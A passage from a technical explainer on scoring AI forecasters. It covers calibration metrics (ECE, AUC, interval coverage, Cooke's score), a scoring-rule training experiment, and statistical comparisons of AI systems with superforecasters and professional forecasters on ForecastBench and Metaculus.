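The points lie above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, so the model was overconfident, meaning its forecasts were too close to 0 and 1. A general tendency to expect "yes" would instead put all the points below the diagonal. An underconfident model's points rise more steeply than the diagonal.

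*Expected calibration error* (ECE) condenses the diagram into one number, the average distance between forecast and frequency, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin:

$$\text{ECE}=\sum_{b=1}^{B}\frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\bar y_b-\bar p_b\bigr|$$

Here N is the number of forecasts, B is the number of bins, and n is the number of forecasts in bin b. The two averages are the share of the bin's events that happened and the bin's mean forecast. For the 100 forecasts of 0.2 and 0.8, these averages differ by 0.1 in every bin, so the ECE is 0.1.

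ECE depends on the choice of bins. Nel reports 0.120 for Claude Opus 4.5 with ten bins. The merged table gives 0.103 for the same forecasts, and a single bin would give 0.039. Merging bins can only lower the ECE or leave it unchanged, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

ECE also depends on sample size. Even when a forecaster is perfectly calibrated, the events it gives a 70% probability usually won't happen exactly 70% of the time. With ten bins of 30 forecasts each, spread evenly over the scale, chance alone produces an expected ECE of about 0.06. With 300 forecasts in each bin, this falls to about 0.02. Nel's 0.120 is therefore decent evidence of miscalibration, whereas 0.06 from the same number of questions would have been hardly any evidence.

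Sampling error affects Murphy's terms as well. Nel's ten bins give an uncertainty of 0.241, a discrimination of 0.034 and a calibration error of 0.020, which yield the reported Brier score of 0.227 (0.241 − 0.034 + 0.020). Perfect recalibration would therefore have lowered the score by at most 0.020, to 0.207, and probably by less, since roughly 0.007 of the calibration error is due to chance.

A low ECE alone doesn't show that forecasts are good. Always forecasting the base rate gives an ECE of zero and requires no knowledge of the individual questions. Errors can also cancel inside a bin. Suppose a model assigns 0.42 to events that happen 58% of the time, and equally often assigns 0.58 to events that happen 42% of the time. If both forecasts fall into one bin, the average forecast and the event rate are both 0.50, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE even though the model gives the less likely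 events the higher probability.

### Measuring ranking with AUC

The *area under the receiver operating characteristic curve* (AUC) measures only how well forecasts rank events. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, counting ties as half. Random guessing gives an AUC of about 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

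In the example with 0.2 and 0.8, there are 50 × 50 = 2,500 pairs of one event that happened and one that didn't. In 35 × 35 = 1,225 pairs, the event that happened had the higher forecast. Another 1,050 pairs are ties and count as half each, so the AUC is (1,225 + 525)/2,500 = 0.70. Swapping the two forecasts reverses the ranking, which lowers the AUC to 0.30 but leaves Murphy's discrimination term unchanged.

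AUC depends only on how the forecasts are ordered. Changing every 0.2 to 0.3 and every 0.8 to 0.7 would remove the calibration error and leave the AUC at 0.70. A model can therefore have a respectable AUC even if its probabilities are badly calibrated. *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026) compared a model's stated chances of resolving 87 open conjectures in geometric analysis with its results. The stated chances averaged 61.7%, but the model resolved only nine conjectures (10.3%). Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 from answering 50% every time and the 0.093 from always forecasting the true rate.

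The AUC was still 0.714. The model resolved three of the nine conjectures it gave at least an 80% chance, and two of the 42 it gave less than 60%. Someone deciding which problems to try first could use that ranking, as long as they ignored the probabilities. With only nine successes, though, the AUC is quite uncertain.

### Coverage of intervals

For continuous quantities, the simplest check of calibration is *coverage*, the share of intervals that contain the true value. *QuantSightBench* tested 11 models on 1,000 numerical questions that resolved between September 2025 and January 2026, such as the size of the annual silver deficit. The models could search a fixed collection of earlier news articles before giving a 90% interval. None reached 90% coverage. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest with 79.1%, Grok 4 had 76.4%, GPT-5.4 had 75.3%, and DeepSeek v3.2 had 61.5%. On 1,000 questions, a calibrated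 forecaster's coverage would typically differ from 90% by only about one percentage point by chance.

Most models' intervals contained the true value more than 80% of the time when it was between 1 and 10, but less than 65% of the time when it was above 100,000. Coverage also fell from about 86% after one round of searching to 65% after five. The extra searching probably didn't cause the misses, since models are likely to search longer on harder questions. All the models widened their intervals when their estimates were further off, but not by enough.

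Very wide intervals can also have good coverage, so *QuantSightBench* uses the interval score as well. It applies the score to logarithms of the values so that questions with answers in the millions don't outweigh questions about percentages. GPT-5.1 scored better than GPT-5.4, although its coverage was slightly lower (74.6%). Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a relatively poor score and covered only 68.0% of outcomes, so its intervals were often wide and still missed the outcome.

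### Cooke's calibration score

Roger Cooke's method for weighting human experts uses a more detailed check. Experts answer questions whose true answers the evaluator knows or will learn. For each question, an expert gives three values, which the true answer should have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below. These values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is calibrated, the bins should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers across all the questions. The difference between the observed and expected shares is measured with the KL divergence, as described in *Kullback-Leibler divergence*, a page from TU Delft's course on expert judgment.

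Suppose an expert answers 20 questions and the four bins contain 4, 6, 6 and 4 of the true values, or shares of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The divergence is

$$2\times 0.2\ln\frac{0.2}{0.05}+2\times 0.3\ln\frac{0.3}{0.45}=0.555-0.243=0.311$$

Multiplying 0.311 by twice the number of questions gives a test statistic of 2 × 20 × 0.311 = 12.4. If the expert is calibrated and the questions are independent, this statistic approximately follows a chi-square distribution with three degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of bins. Cooke's calibration score is the p-value, the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. Here it is about 0.006, so bad luck is an unlikely explanation. The expert was overconfident, since the 90% intervals contained only 12 of the 20 values.

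A higher score is better, unlike with the Brier score. The chi-square approximation is rough for 20 questions because a calibrated expert would average only one value in each outer bin. The score also depends on the number of questions, so it is comparable only between experts who answered the same number. With ten questions, the same shares would give a p-value of about 0.10.

In an invented example from TU Delft's course, experts answer five questions about Dutch eating habits. One expert gives narrow ranges, such as 44% to 49% for the share of adults who eat fruit daily. Four of the five true values fall outside these ranges, and the expert's calibration score is about 0.002. Another gives much wider ranges, misses once, and scores about 0.61. Because wide ranges make calibration easier, Cooke's method combines the calibration score with an information score that rewards narrower distributions.

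### Training one model with five scoring rules

*How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* used several of these measures to test whether the choice of proper scoring rule affects what a model learns. The researchers trained separate copies of OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B with the log, Brier, spherical, Beta(2, 8) and Beta(8, 8) rules. Each copy trained for 200 steps on the same 7,076 questions about news events, accompanied by articles from before the forecast date. In each step, a copy answered 32 questions eight times each.

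The researchers tested every copy on 965 other questions, five times each. The table also includes a constant forecast of 28.5%, the share of test events that happened. Lower values are better for every metric except AUC.

| Version | Brier score | Log score | ECE | AUC | Average output in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant 28.5% | 0.204 | 0.598 | 0 | 0.5 | – |
| Untrained | 0.1861 | 0.5585 | 0.1099 | 0.7248 | 663 |
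| Log | 0.1653 | 0.5132 | 0.0434 | 0.7407 | 454 |
| Brier | 0.1648 | 0.5185 | 0.0568 | 0.7511 | 1,089 |
| Spherical | 0.1680 | 0.5273 | 0.0538 | 0.7353 | 363 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 0.1677 | 0.5223 | 0.0449 | 0.7372 | 790 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 0.1731 | 0.5536 | 0.0954 | 0.7366 | 2,692 |

The constant forecast, which always predicts the test set's base rate, has the best ECE in the table but the worst Brier score, 0.204. Nobody could know that rate in advance, but using it gave the forecast little advantage, because the training set's rate of 27.0% would also have scored 0.204. The untrained model beat the constant forecast by only 0.018 on the Brier score. Training on the Brier or log score roughly doubled that lead, to 0.039.

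Training improved calibration more clearly than ranking. ECE fell by about half or more under every rule except Beta(8, 8), while AUC rose by at most 0.026. Beta(8, 8) puts little weight on probabilities far from 0.5, which may explain its poor calibration on a test where most events didn't happen.

To look for differences behind the similar Brier scores, the researchers used a decomposition that Ville Satopää, Tetlock and colleagues published in 2021. It attributes differences in the expected Brier score to *bias*, *information* and *noise* (BIN). Bias is a tendency to state probabilities that are too high or too low across all questions. Information is the variation in forecasts that tracks the outcomes, and noise is the variation that doesn't. If a model's forecasts average 45% when 30% of events happen, the excess is bias. If it is given the same articles twice and outputs 0.3 and then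 0.6, the difference is noise.

Murphy's calibration error can't separate bias from noise, because both move stated probabilities away from the observed frequencies. BIN separates them by assuming that hidden, normally distributed signals lie behind the forecasts and outcomes, and estimating how those signals vary together. Its results depend on this assumption. The next table gives each component's estimated contribution to the improvement, as a percentage of the untrained model's Brier score. A negative number means the component got worse.

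| Training rule | Bias | Noise | Information | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 6.1 | 2.6 | 1.3 | 10.0 |
| Brier | 5.8 | 0.4 | 3.7 | 9.9 |
| Spherical | 6.4 | −0.4 | 2.2 | 8.1 |
| Beta(2, 8) | 6.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 | 8.9 |
| Beta(8, 8) | 3.7 | −1.6 | 3.7 | 5.8 |

Reduced bias contributed the most to the improvement under every scoring rule, or tied for the most. The trained versions also gave low probabilities much more often than the untrained one. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning that most questions of this kind resolve to "no", which is useful but isn't insight into particular events. Log and Brier training produced nearly the same total improvement, but log training reduced noise more and Brier training added more information. The researchers suggest that information matters most when ranking events by likelihood, while low noise matters most when acting on a single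 forecast.

The main table rests on one training run per rule. An appendix reports three runs each for log and Brier, which differ only in the random seed:

| Training rule | Brier score, three runs | Mean Brier score | Mean log score | Mean ECE | Mean AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.1638, 0.1644, 0.1670 | 0.1651 | 0.5126 | 0.0426 | 0.7395 |
| Brier | 0.1682, 0.1669, 0.1635 | 0.1662 | 0.5242 | 0.0655 | 0.7395 |

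Here log training has the better average Brier score, and Brier training no longer has an advantage in AUC. The gap of 0.0005 between the two rules in the main table is about a tenth of the spread between runs of Brier training, so it is too small to show which rule is better. Log training still has lower ECE on average. The BIN profiles also still differ on average, with more information under Brier training and less bias and noise under log training. The fitted model gives each of these differences a probability above 99.9%, but that seems too confident as a claim about the rules in general, given three runs per rule on one base model.

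The ranking also depends on whether one scores a single answer per question or the median of five. Beta(2, 8) has the lowest Brier score for single answers, at 0.1653, and Brier training has the lowest for medians, at 0.1610. Taking the median improves even the untrained model's score, from 0.1861 to 0.1788, which is about a third of the improvement from training.

The other three rules had no repeated runs, and all five used the same settings, which may suit some rules better than others. The rules also didn't get equal computation, despite equal numbers of steps and answers, because the Beta(8, 8) version wrote about seven times as much text as the spherical version. The improvement over the untrained model is well supported for most of the rules, but the experiment doesn't show which rule is best.

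### Are frontier models over- or underconfident?

The evidence on future events is mixed, though it leans towards overconfidence for single models. Nel found overconfidence in all five models tested. GPT-5.2 had the worst ECE, 0.395, but that figure is probably inflated. The prompt asked for a "yes" or "no" and then for the model's confidence that the answer was "yes", but GPT-5.2 had presumably answered "no" in many cases and reported its confidence in that answer. It gave a number below 50 only once, although most of the events didn't happen. When it gave a number above 90, only about 34% of the events happened, so about 66% of its answers should have been wrong if those numbers were probabilities of "yes", but only 27.7% were. Even if the numbers are read as confidence in the answer given, GPT-5.2 was overconfident, with an average confidence of 80% and an accuracy of 65%.

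*Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) also reports substantial overconfidence in six models that forecast scientific advances. On yes-or-no questions about whether an advance would happen, GPT-5.4 was right 49.1% of the time, while always answering "no" would have been right 57% of the time. Many of the "no" questions are altered versions of real findings, and it may be nearly impossible to tell them from the originals in advance. A well-calibrated model would have given them probabilities close to the base rate.

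Intervals show the same tendency. Coverage was low in *QuantSightBench*, and in *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) found that models' 99% intervals contained the answer only 65% of the time on average. Their questions ask for rough estimates of existing quantities, so their result is only indirect evidence about forecasts.

Some forecasting systems are underconfident. *AIA Forecaster* (2025), a report on a system that averages several forecasts, found that pushing the average towards 0 or 1 significantly improved the Brier score, which suggests that the averages were too close to 0.5. Averaging alone can cause this. If several forecasters each have different evidence for the same conclusion, the combined evidence justifies a more extreme probability than the average of their forecasts.

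The usual correction, *Platt scaling*, multiplies the log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), by a constant and sometimes adds a second constant. With a multiplier of √3, a forecast of 0.7 becomes 0.81. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied this multiplier to its own averaged forecasts, and the Brier score got slightly worse, rising from 0.1517 to 0.1542. So averaged forecasts aren't always too cautious, or at least not by that much.

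The same system can be miscalibrated in different directions on different topics. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that its model tended to be overconfident on questions from Polymarket and underconfident on questions from DBnomics, a database of economic statistics. Pooling the two could make the model look well calibrated when it is miscalibrated on both, so the paper fits a shared correction plus an adjustment for each source. Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026) report in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* that even models fine-tuned for forecasting can be accurate and still poorly calibrated. Anyone who wants to correct a model's probabilities should fit the correction on resolved questions of the same kind, using probabilities elicited and averaged in the same way, and then test it on questions not used in the fitting.

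## Comparing one forecaster with another

An average score depends on the questions as well as the forecaster, because of the uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition. Comparing a new model's score with one that people earned on other questions therefore shows very little, unless the comparison corrects for the difference in difficulty.

### Shared questions

The simplest correction is to give both forecasters the same questions on the same date and subtract one score from the other, question by question. Here are two forecasters on four questions:

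| Outcome | A's forecast | B's forecast | A's Brier score | B's Brier score | Difference (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.04 | −0.03 |
| No | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.09 | 0.16 | −0.07 |
| No | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.25 | 0.11 |
| Yes | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
| Average | | | 0.275 | 0.235 | 0.04 |

A's scores have a standard deviation of 0.29 and B's have one of 0.19, but the question-by-question differences between them have a standard deviation of only 0.11, because both forecasters scored worse on the hard questions. Dividing 0.11 by the square root of four, the number of questions, gives a standard error of about 0.05 for the average difference, so B's lead of 0.04 could easily be luck.

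Suppose the real average difference between two forecasters is 0.01, and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.10 per question. An evaluator who tests at the 5% level and wants an 80% chance of detecting the difference (80% *power*) needs

$$n=(1.96+0.84)^2\times\left(\frac{0.10}{0.01}\right)^2=784$$

questions, or about 780. The 1.96 comes from the 5% level and the 0.84 from the 80% power. A real difference of 0.02 would need only a quarter as many questions.

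Comparing two forecasters takes many more questions when they don't answer the same ones. The intervals that Li and colleagues reported for Claude on Polymarket questions imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.2 for a single question's Brier score. With separate sets of questions of equal average difficulty, detecting a difference of 0.01 in average Brier score would take about 6,300 questions per forecaster.

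The figure of 780 also assumes that the questions are independent. If they come in groups of five about the same event, and the differences within a group have a correlation of 0.5, each question provides a third as much information. The test then needs about 2,350 questions, and few published comparisons have close to that many.

### Baselines and difficulty

If two forecasters never answered the same questions, an evaluator can compare each with a simple baseline on the questions it answered. The *Brier skill score* is 1 minus the forecaster's average Brier score divided by the baseline's. In the scoring-rule experiment described earlier, the version trained on the Brier score had a skill of 1 − 0.1648/0.204, or about 19%, against a constant forecast of the base rate. But some questions leave more room than others for improving on a base rate, so a skill of 19% may be harder to achieve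 on elections than on the weather.

Another approach estimates each question's difficulty from the scores of everyone who answered it. Suppose A answers questions 1 and 2 and scores 0.10 and 0.30, while B answers questions 2 and 3 and scores 0.25 and 0.35. B's average is worse, at 0.30 against 0.20, but B did better by 0.05 on the question they both answered. If each score is the sum of a forecaster effect and a question effect, A would have scored 0.40 on question 3 and B would have scored 0.05 on question 1. B's average over all three questions would then be better than A's by 0.05.

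The result in this example depends entirely on question 2, so a real adjustment needs many questions that more than one forecaster has answered. The adjustment also assumes that a hard question is equally hard for everyone, which is probably false for some questions, such as one that requires reading a long table of data.

### ForecastBench

ForecastBench, a live benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, relies on difficulty adjustment to compare today's AI systems with *superforecasters* who made their forecasts in 2024. Superforecasters are people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis of the benchmark's public code and data, describes the scoring in detail.

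Each round has 500 questions. Half are *dataset questions*, which a program generates from templates and time series such as economic statistics, share prices, counts of armed conflicts and Wikipedia data. The other half are *market questions* from Manifold, Metaculus, Polymarket and the RAND Forecasting Initiative. Metaculus isn't strictly a market, but its crowd forecast serves as the price. Each market question comes with the price from ten days before the forecasts are due.

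The human baseline is the median forecast of 39 superforecasters, who forecast once, on 21 July 2024. They saw market prices too, and one wrote that "the current market price of 36% is about right". Of their 90 market questions, 57 had resolved by August 2026.

On the main leaderboard, the difficulty of a market question is the Brier score of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. The superforecasters averaged 0.0830 on their 57 questions and the market averaged 0.1003, so the superforecasters' adjusted score is −0.0173. Dataset questions have no price, so ForecastBench estimates their difficulty from the scores of many forecasters, much as in the example with A and B. The Forecasting Research Institute tested several methods on simulated forecasters whose true ranking it knew. According to Dominus, rankings from difficulty-adjusted scores correlated at 0.91 with the true ranking,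 compared with 0.78 for Brier skill scores and 0.64 for raw Brier scores.

Since 4 March 2026, the leaderboard has shown a *Brier Index* in which higher is better:

$$\text{Brier Index}=100\times\left(1-\sqrt{\text{adjusted score}+C}\right)$$

C is the average difficulty of the questions in the pool, which was 0.0769 for market questions on 11 August 2026. Adding C to the superforecasters' −0.0173 gives 0.0596. The square root of that is 0.244, so their index is 75.6. A forecaster who always answers 50% gets an index of about 50.

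Index values from different dates aren't comparable, because C changes as questions resolve. The superforecasters' market index fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although their forecasts and adjusted score stayed the same. Changes in C don't affect the ranking on any one day, since everyone gets the same C, but the adjusted score is the better number to quote.

### The claim of parity with superforecasters

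*AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* (Forecasting Research Institute, July 2026) reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The post responded to *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, an Astral Codex Ten essay from earlier that month. The best system, from the company Cassi AI, breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent information, and combines the forecasts of several language models.

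The institute tested the hypothesis that each system was as accurate as the superforecasters. The one-sided p-values were 0.41 for Cassi, 0.16 and 0.15 for two submissions from xAI, and 0.14 for one from Google DeepMind. A p-value of 0.14 means that a gap at least this large would arise 14% of the time between two equally accurate forecasters, so the test can't rule out equal accuracy, though it can't rule out a modest gap either.

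On market questions alone, Cassi's system ranked above the superforecasters. The institute considers this notable because these questions often require judgment about unusual events. Dominus gives Cassi's adjusted score as −0.0220 (95% interval −0.0403 to −0.0055) and the superforecasters' as −0.0173 (−0.0354 to −0.0016). Cassi leads by 0.0047, but combining the two intervals puts the true difference anywhere from about 0.029 in Cassi's favour to 0.020 in the superforecasters'. The data are compatible with equal performance and with a considerable advantage for either side.

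The evidence is stronger on dataset questions. By July, a preliminary leaderboard that uses only these questions ranked 17 submissions above the superforecasters. Doing well on them mostly requires looking up data and establishing base rates, which language models do quickly and thoroughly.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected a week later. Its main complaint, in *Not So Fast* (Good Judgment, 2026), is that ForecastBench compares AI systems that keep improving with a fixed human baseline. The superforecasters worked largely alone in 2024 and updated little, whereas they normally discuss and revise their forecasts. Good Judgment cites randomised trials in which teams did better than individuals. It also argues that some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, are really dataset questions. Good Judgment's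 *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* adds that AI developers get several attempts, while the superforecasters had one.

The Forecasting Research Institute had already conceded part of this in its July post. It listed the 2024 baseline as a caveat, said that the statistical link to that baseline becomes less reliable over time, and described the results as "more consistent with superforecaster parity than with outperformance". It also promised a new round with superforecasters in autumn 2026. That would address the complaint about the baseline's age, but not the one about working alone unless the format also changes.

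The old baseline could favour either side. Superforecasters in 2026 can use AI for research and might do better than they did in 2024. But traders can use the same tools, so today's market prices may be harder to beat than those the superforecasters beat in 2024. For dataset questions, the comparison also depends on the scores of other forecasters used to link the two periods. Resolving this uncertainty requires a new round in which both sides forecast the same questions.

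Some commentary claims more than the data support. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* states that AI forecasters "now equal or beat top human performance" on traditional questions. It also reports that specialists still expect top superforecasters to beat AI on conditional questions, such as how an election result would change the chance of a stock market crash.

### Copying the market price

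A system that repeats the market price in its prompt gets the same score as the market, even if it has no other information about the event. Small copying errors worsen the score only slightly. Random errors with a standard deviation of five percentage points raise the expected Brier score by 0.05² = 0.0025.

Good Judgment cites an earlier finding by the Forecasting Research Institute that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was given. A correlation that high is suspicious, but it doesn't prove that the model copied the prices. According to Dominus, half of ForecastBench's market questions have a price within five points of 0 or 100%, and any competent forecaster will agree with the market on most of those.

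ForecastBench provides more direct evidence because it runs its baseline models on the same questions with and without the market price. Their median market index was 51.5 without the price and 68.1 with it, and the score was higher with the price in 29 of 30 pairs of runs. Submitting the price itself as the forecast would have scored about 70.9. So the models relied heavily on the price, and their adjustments to it made their forecasts worse on average.

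External systems don't have such paired runs. Some of these systems match the market closely. One anonymous submission had 67% of its forecasts within half a percentage point of the price. But developers don't publish their prompts, and a system could also find a current price through its own search.

### Did any of 527 entrants beat the price?

For each of 527 entrants with at least 50 resolved market questions, Dominus subtracted the market's Brier score from the entrant's score on each question. To estimate the uncertainty, Dominus resampled each entrant's questions with replacement 2,000 times and recalculated the average difference each time. 442 entrants did significantly worse than the market, and none did significantly better after Dominus corrected for the number of tests.

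The correction is necessary because some entrants would appear to beat the market by luck. If all 527 equalled it, about 13 would have a 95% interval entirely on the winning side. Dominus used the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep the share of false findings at 5%. It requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05/527, or about 0.0001, unless enough others are also small. Cassi's system had the smallest, 0.004, and the superforecasters had the next smallest, 0.017, so neither passed.

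Several details of the method affect what this result means:

- The test uses the price on the day forecasts were due, not the price in the prompt, which was ten days older. On about 3,200 questions with both prices, the newer one had a Brier score of 0.0767 and the older one 0.0843. A perfect copier of the price it saw would therefore appear 0.0076 worse than the market, so the figure of 442 probably overstates how many entrants did worse than the price they were given. In a simpler count without significance tests, 204 of the 273 entries on the leaderboard were at or below the score for copying the older price.
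- Dominus corrected the tests for beating the market separately from the tests for losing to it. With two-sided tests in a single correction, the hundreds of clear losers would relax the threshold to about 0.04. Cassi's system and the superforecasters, with two-sided p-values of about 0.008 and 0.034, would then almost certainly count as beating the market. Separate corrections are still defensible, because a 5% error rate among some 440 findings allows about 22 mistakes, and both winners could be among them.
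- Dominus argues that it is fair to test Cassi and the superforecasters without correction because other people had singled them out beforehand. This works for the superforecasters, whom the benchmark has used as its reference since 2024. It works less well for Cassi, because the Forecasting Research Institute singled out its system for a high rank on much of the same data.
- Drawing questions one at a time treats them as independent. The superforecasters' 57 questions all date from the same day, and some may share causes, so their interval may be too narrow.

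Most entrants clearly did worse than the due-date price. It is unclear whether the best ones beat it. With 57 questions, even a real advantage of 0.0173 would be significant in an uncorrected test only about half the time.

### Testing for information beyond the price

A forecaster's predictions can score worse than the market's and still contain information that the market price lacks. Suppose the market gives a 60% probability to each of 1,000 events. A model assigns 80% to half of them, of which 66% happen, and 40% to the rest, of which 54% happen. The model's Brier score is 0.256, which is worse than the market's 0.240, but its forecasts separate more likely events from less likely ones, which the market's uniform 60% does not.

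To detect this, an evaluator can blend the two forecasts. Let m be the price, p the model's forecast and y the outcome. The blend is m + w(p − m), and the weight that gives the best Brier score is

$$w=\frac{\sum (y-m)(p-m)}{\sum (p-m)^2}$$

In the example, the model's forecasts are 0.2 above or below the price, and the event rates are 0.06 above or below it in the same directions, so w is (0.06 × 0.2)/0.2² = 0.3. The blend gives 66% and 54%, and its score of 0.236 is better than both the market's and the model's. If a model only copied the price with random errors, w would be close to zero. The evaluator should choose the weight on one set of questions and test the blend on another, because a weight fitted and tested on the same questions can never make the score worse.

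The market price has to be from the same time as the forecast. If the evaluator uses a price from ten days earlier, a system that looks up the current price will seem to have independent information. Withholding the price from the prompt helps, but only if the evaluator also blocks it in search results and news articles.

Good Judgment describes a *Financial Times* backtest of an AI forecasting system on the US Federal Reserve's interest rate decisions from November 2024 onwards. The system did about as well as the market, and its explanation for one meeting was that it had "relied heavily on market-based trackers". Superforecasters reportedly did better than both. Before the September 2025 meeting, they put the probability of a cut at 100%, while the market put it in the low 90s. The Federal Reserve schedules only eight such meetings a year, so the backtest has far too few questions for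 the kind of test described above.

### Accuracy and betting returns

Prophet Arena reports simulated betting returns as well as accuracy, because a forecaster can make money betting against the market without beating the market's Brier score. The Brier score measures how far a forecast is from the outcome, but with a fixed stake on every question, the return depends on whether the forecast is above or below the market price.

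Suppose a contract that pays $1 if an event happens costs 11 cents, and the event's true probability is 15%. One model gives a probability of 10% and another gives 40%. The first is much more accurate, with an expected Brier score only 0.0025 above the minimum, compared with 0.0625 for the second. But a trader who relied on the first model would bet against the event at 89 cents and lose 4.5% of the stake on average, while a trader who relied on the second would bet on the event and gain 36% on average.

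Returns are also very noisy. In this example, a dollar bet on the event is usually lost but occasionally returns about $9. Even with an expected gain of 36%, a bettor would need more than 600 independent bets to have an 80% chance of showing that the strategy is profitable.

Real bettors also choose their markets and stakes, whereas a benchmark requires an answer to almost every question. The Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that the company FutureSearch had earned 6% since June on a $100,000 Kalshi portfolio by betting where its AI disagreed with the market price. A developer behind another company, Preseen, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months, which required large, repeated bets as well as good forecasts. Luck probably contributed too, since the return was the sixth-best in Kalshi's history.

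### Bots against professional forecasters

Metaculus's FutureEval tournaments avoid the problem of the frozen baseline by giving AI systems ("bots") and ten professional forecasters ("Pros") the same new questions. The results are therefore paired. For a question that resolves to "yes", the bot team's *head-to-head score* is

$$100\times\ln\frac{\text{bot team's probability}}{\text{Pro team's probability}}$$

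and for "no" the formula uses each team's probability of "no". Zero means a tie, and a negative score means the Pros did better. If the bots say 60% and the Pros 75%, the bots get −22 if the event happens and +47 if it doesn't. This is the difference between two log scores, multiplied by 100.

| Season | Bot team's average score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | −21.8 to −0.7 |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | −18.8 to 1.0 |
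| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | about −6.6 to 6.1 |

The spring result comes from *Pros Beat Bots, but the Gap is Nearly Gone* (Wilson, 2026), and the summer result from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). The summer interval in the table is calculated from the reported score and its two-sided p-value of 0.935, which together imply a standard error of about 3.2.

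A score of −20.03 means the bot team typically gave the actual outcome about 18% less probability than the Pros did, and −0.26 means about 0.3% less. The improvement between Q2 2025 and Spring 2026 is about four times its standard error, so it is very unlikely to be due to chance. The further change from spring to summer could easily be due to chance (p = 0.784).

The p-value of 0.935 means that if the teams were equal, a gap of at least 0.26 would arise 93.5% of the time. It is not the probability that they are equal. The interval is consistent with either team being better by about six points. To claim equality, an evaluator has to decide in advance what range of gaps is negligible, then collect enough data for the whole interval to fall within it. The spring tournament had 99 shared questions, with a standard deviation of about 18 points per question. Narrowing the interval to one point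 on either side would take about 1,300 questions.

The result depends heavily on which bots are included. The bot team consists of the ten best bots. Metaculus combines their forecasts, using the median for yes-or-no questions. In the summer, a team of all 274 bots scored −12.08. The small gap therefore applies to a group of the best bots, not to a typical bot.

Metaculus chooses the ten bots by their scores on questions that the Pros didn't answer, which prevents a serious bias. In spring, an individual bot's average score on the questions that both groups answered had a standard error of roughly four points. If all 173 bots had been equally good and their errors independent, choosing the top ten on those shared questions would have made them look about eight points better than they were, more than enough to reverse the result. Real bots tend to make the same errors as one another, so the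 bias would be smaller, but it would still favour the bots.

Individual Pros did better against the bots than one would expect from the team scores. In spring, nine of the ten beat every bot, and in summer four did. Combining forecasts helped the bots. The best single bot in spring scored −4.51 against the Pro team. In spring, the Pros also had three days per question and could read each other's forecasts, while each bot had to submit during the last hour and a half without seeing the Pros' answers.

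*Not So Fast* cites Metaculus as reporting that its Pros had won every quarterly comparison "by a large margin". That was accurate for most results up to Q2 2025, but not for either tournament in 2026.

### The Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI system won the Metaculus Cup for the first time. The cup is a seasonal contest open to people and bots. According to the Hindustan Times, AI systems also came second and fifth, and people came third and fourth. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, and finished ahead of four startups that had raised over $15 million between them.

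This is consistent with the FutureEval result, because the Cup measures something different. Forecasters earn points for as long as their predictions are better than other people's, so they score higher by answering early, answering every question and updating their forecasts. Someone who averages 20 points on 25 questions totals 500, while someone who averages 12 points on 50 questions totals 600 and ranks higher. A forecast made halfway through the time a question is open earns about half as many points as the same forecast made at the start.

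Participation affected the rankings in the Spring 2026 Cup. One of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd, ahead of more than a thousand people. It also came 33rd among the 54 entrants who had answered more than three quarters of the questions, so everyone who beat it was in that group. A bot can check the news on every question each day, which few people have time to do. This helps anyone who needs constantly updated forecasts, but it doesn't show that the bot has better judgment on a given question at a given moment.

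The Cup also has many entrants and, according to Astral Codex Ten, only about fifty questions, so the winner is likely to have been lucky as well as good. Contests that reward only the top places can encourage exaggerated forecasts, although the Cup divides its prize money among people in proportion to their points. Its human entrants aren't necessarily the best in the world, and its questions resolve within about four months. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), an article in the newsletter Telling the Future whose author works with Preseen, compares such results to exhibition matches. Preseen came third in the spring Cup and, according to the *Hindustan Times*, didn't make the top five in the summer.

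## Measuring agreement between a prior and the data

A prior over a parameter can't get a Brier score, because a question about a parameter never resolves. A statistician can still check whether the prior and the data favor very different values. *A limit result for the prior predictive* (Evans and Jang, 2011) describes a *prior-data conflict* as occurring when the likelihood is relatively high where the prior is relatively low.

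A prior may conflict with the data because the expert is mistaken, because the sample is unrepresentative, or because the statistical model is wrong and no parameter value fits the data. The conflict alone doesn't show which of these is the cause. Evans and Moshonov (2006), in *Checking for Prior-Data Conflict*, recommend ruling out a wrong model first, because it makes no sense to compare a prior with data that the model can't explain.

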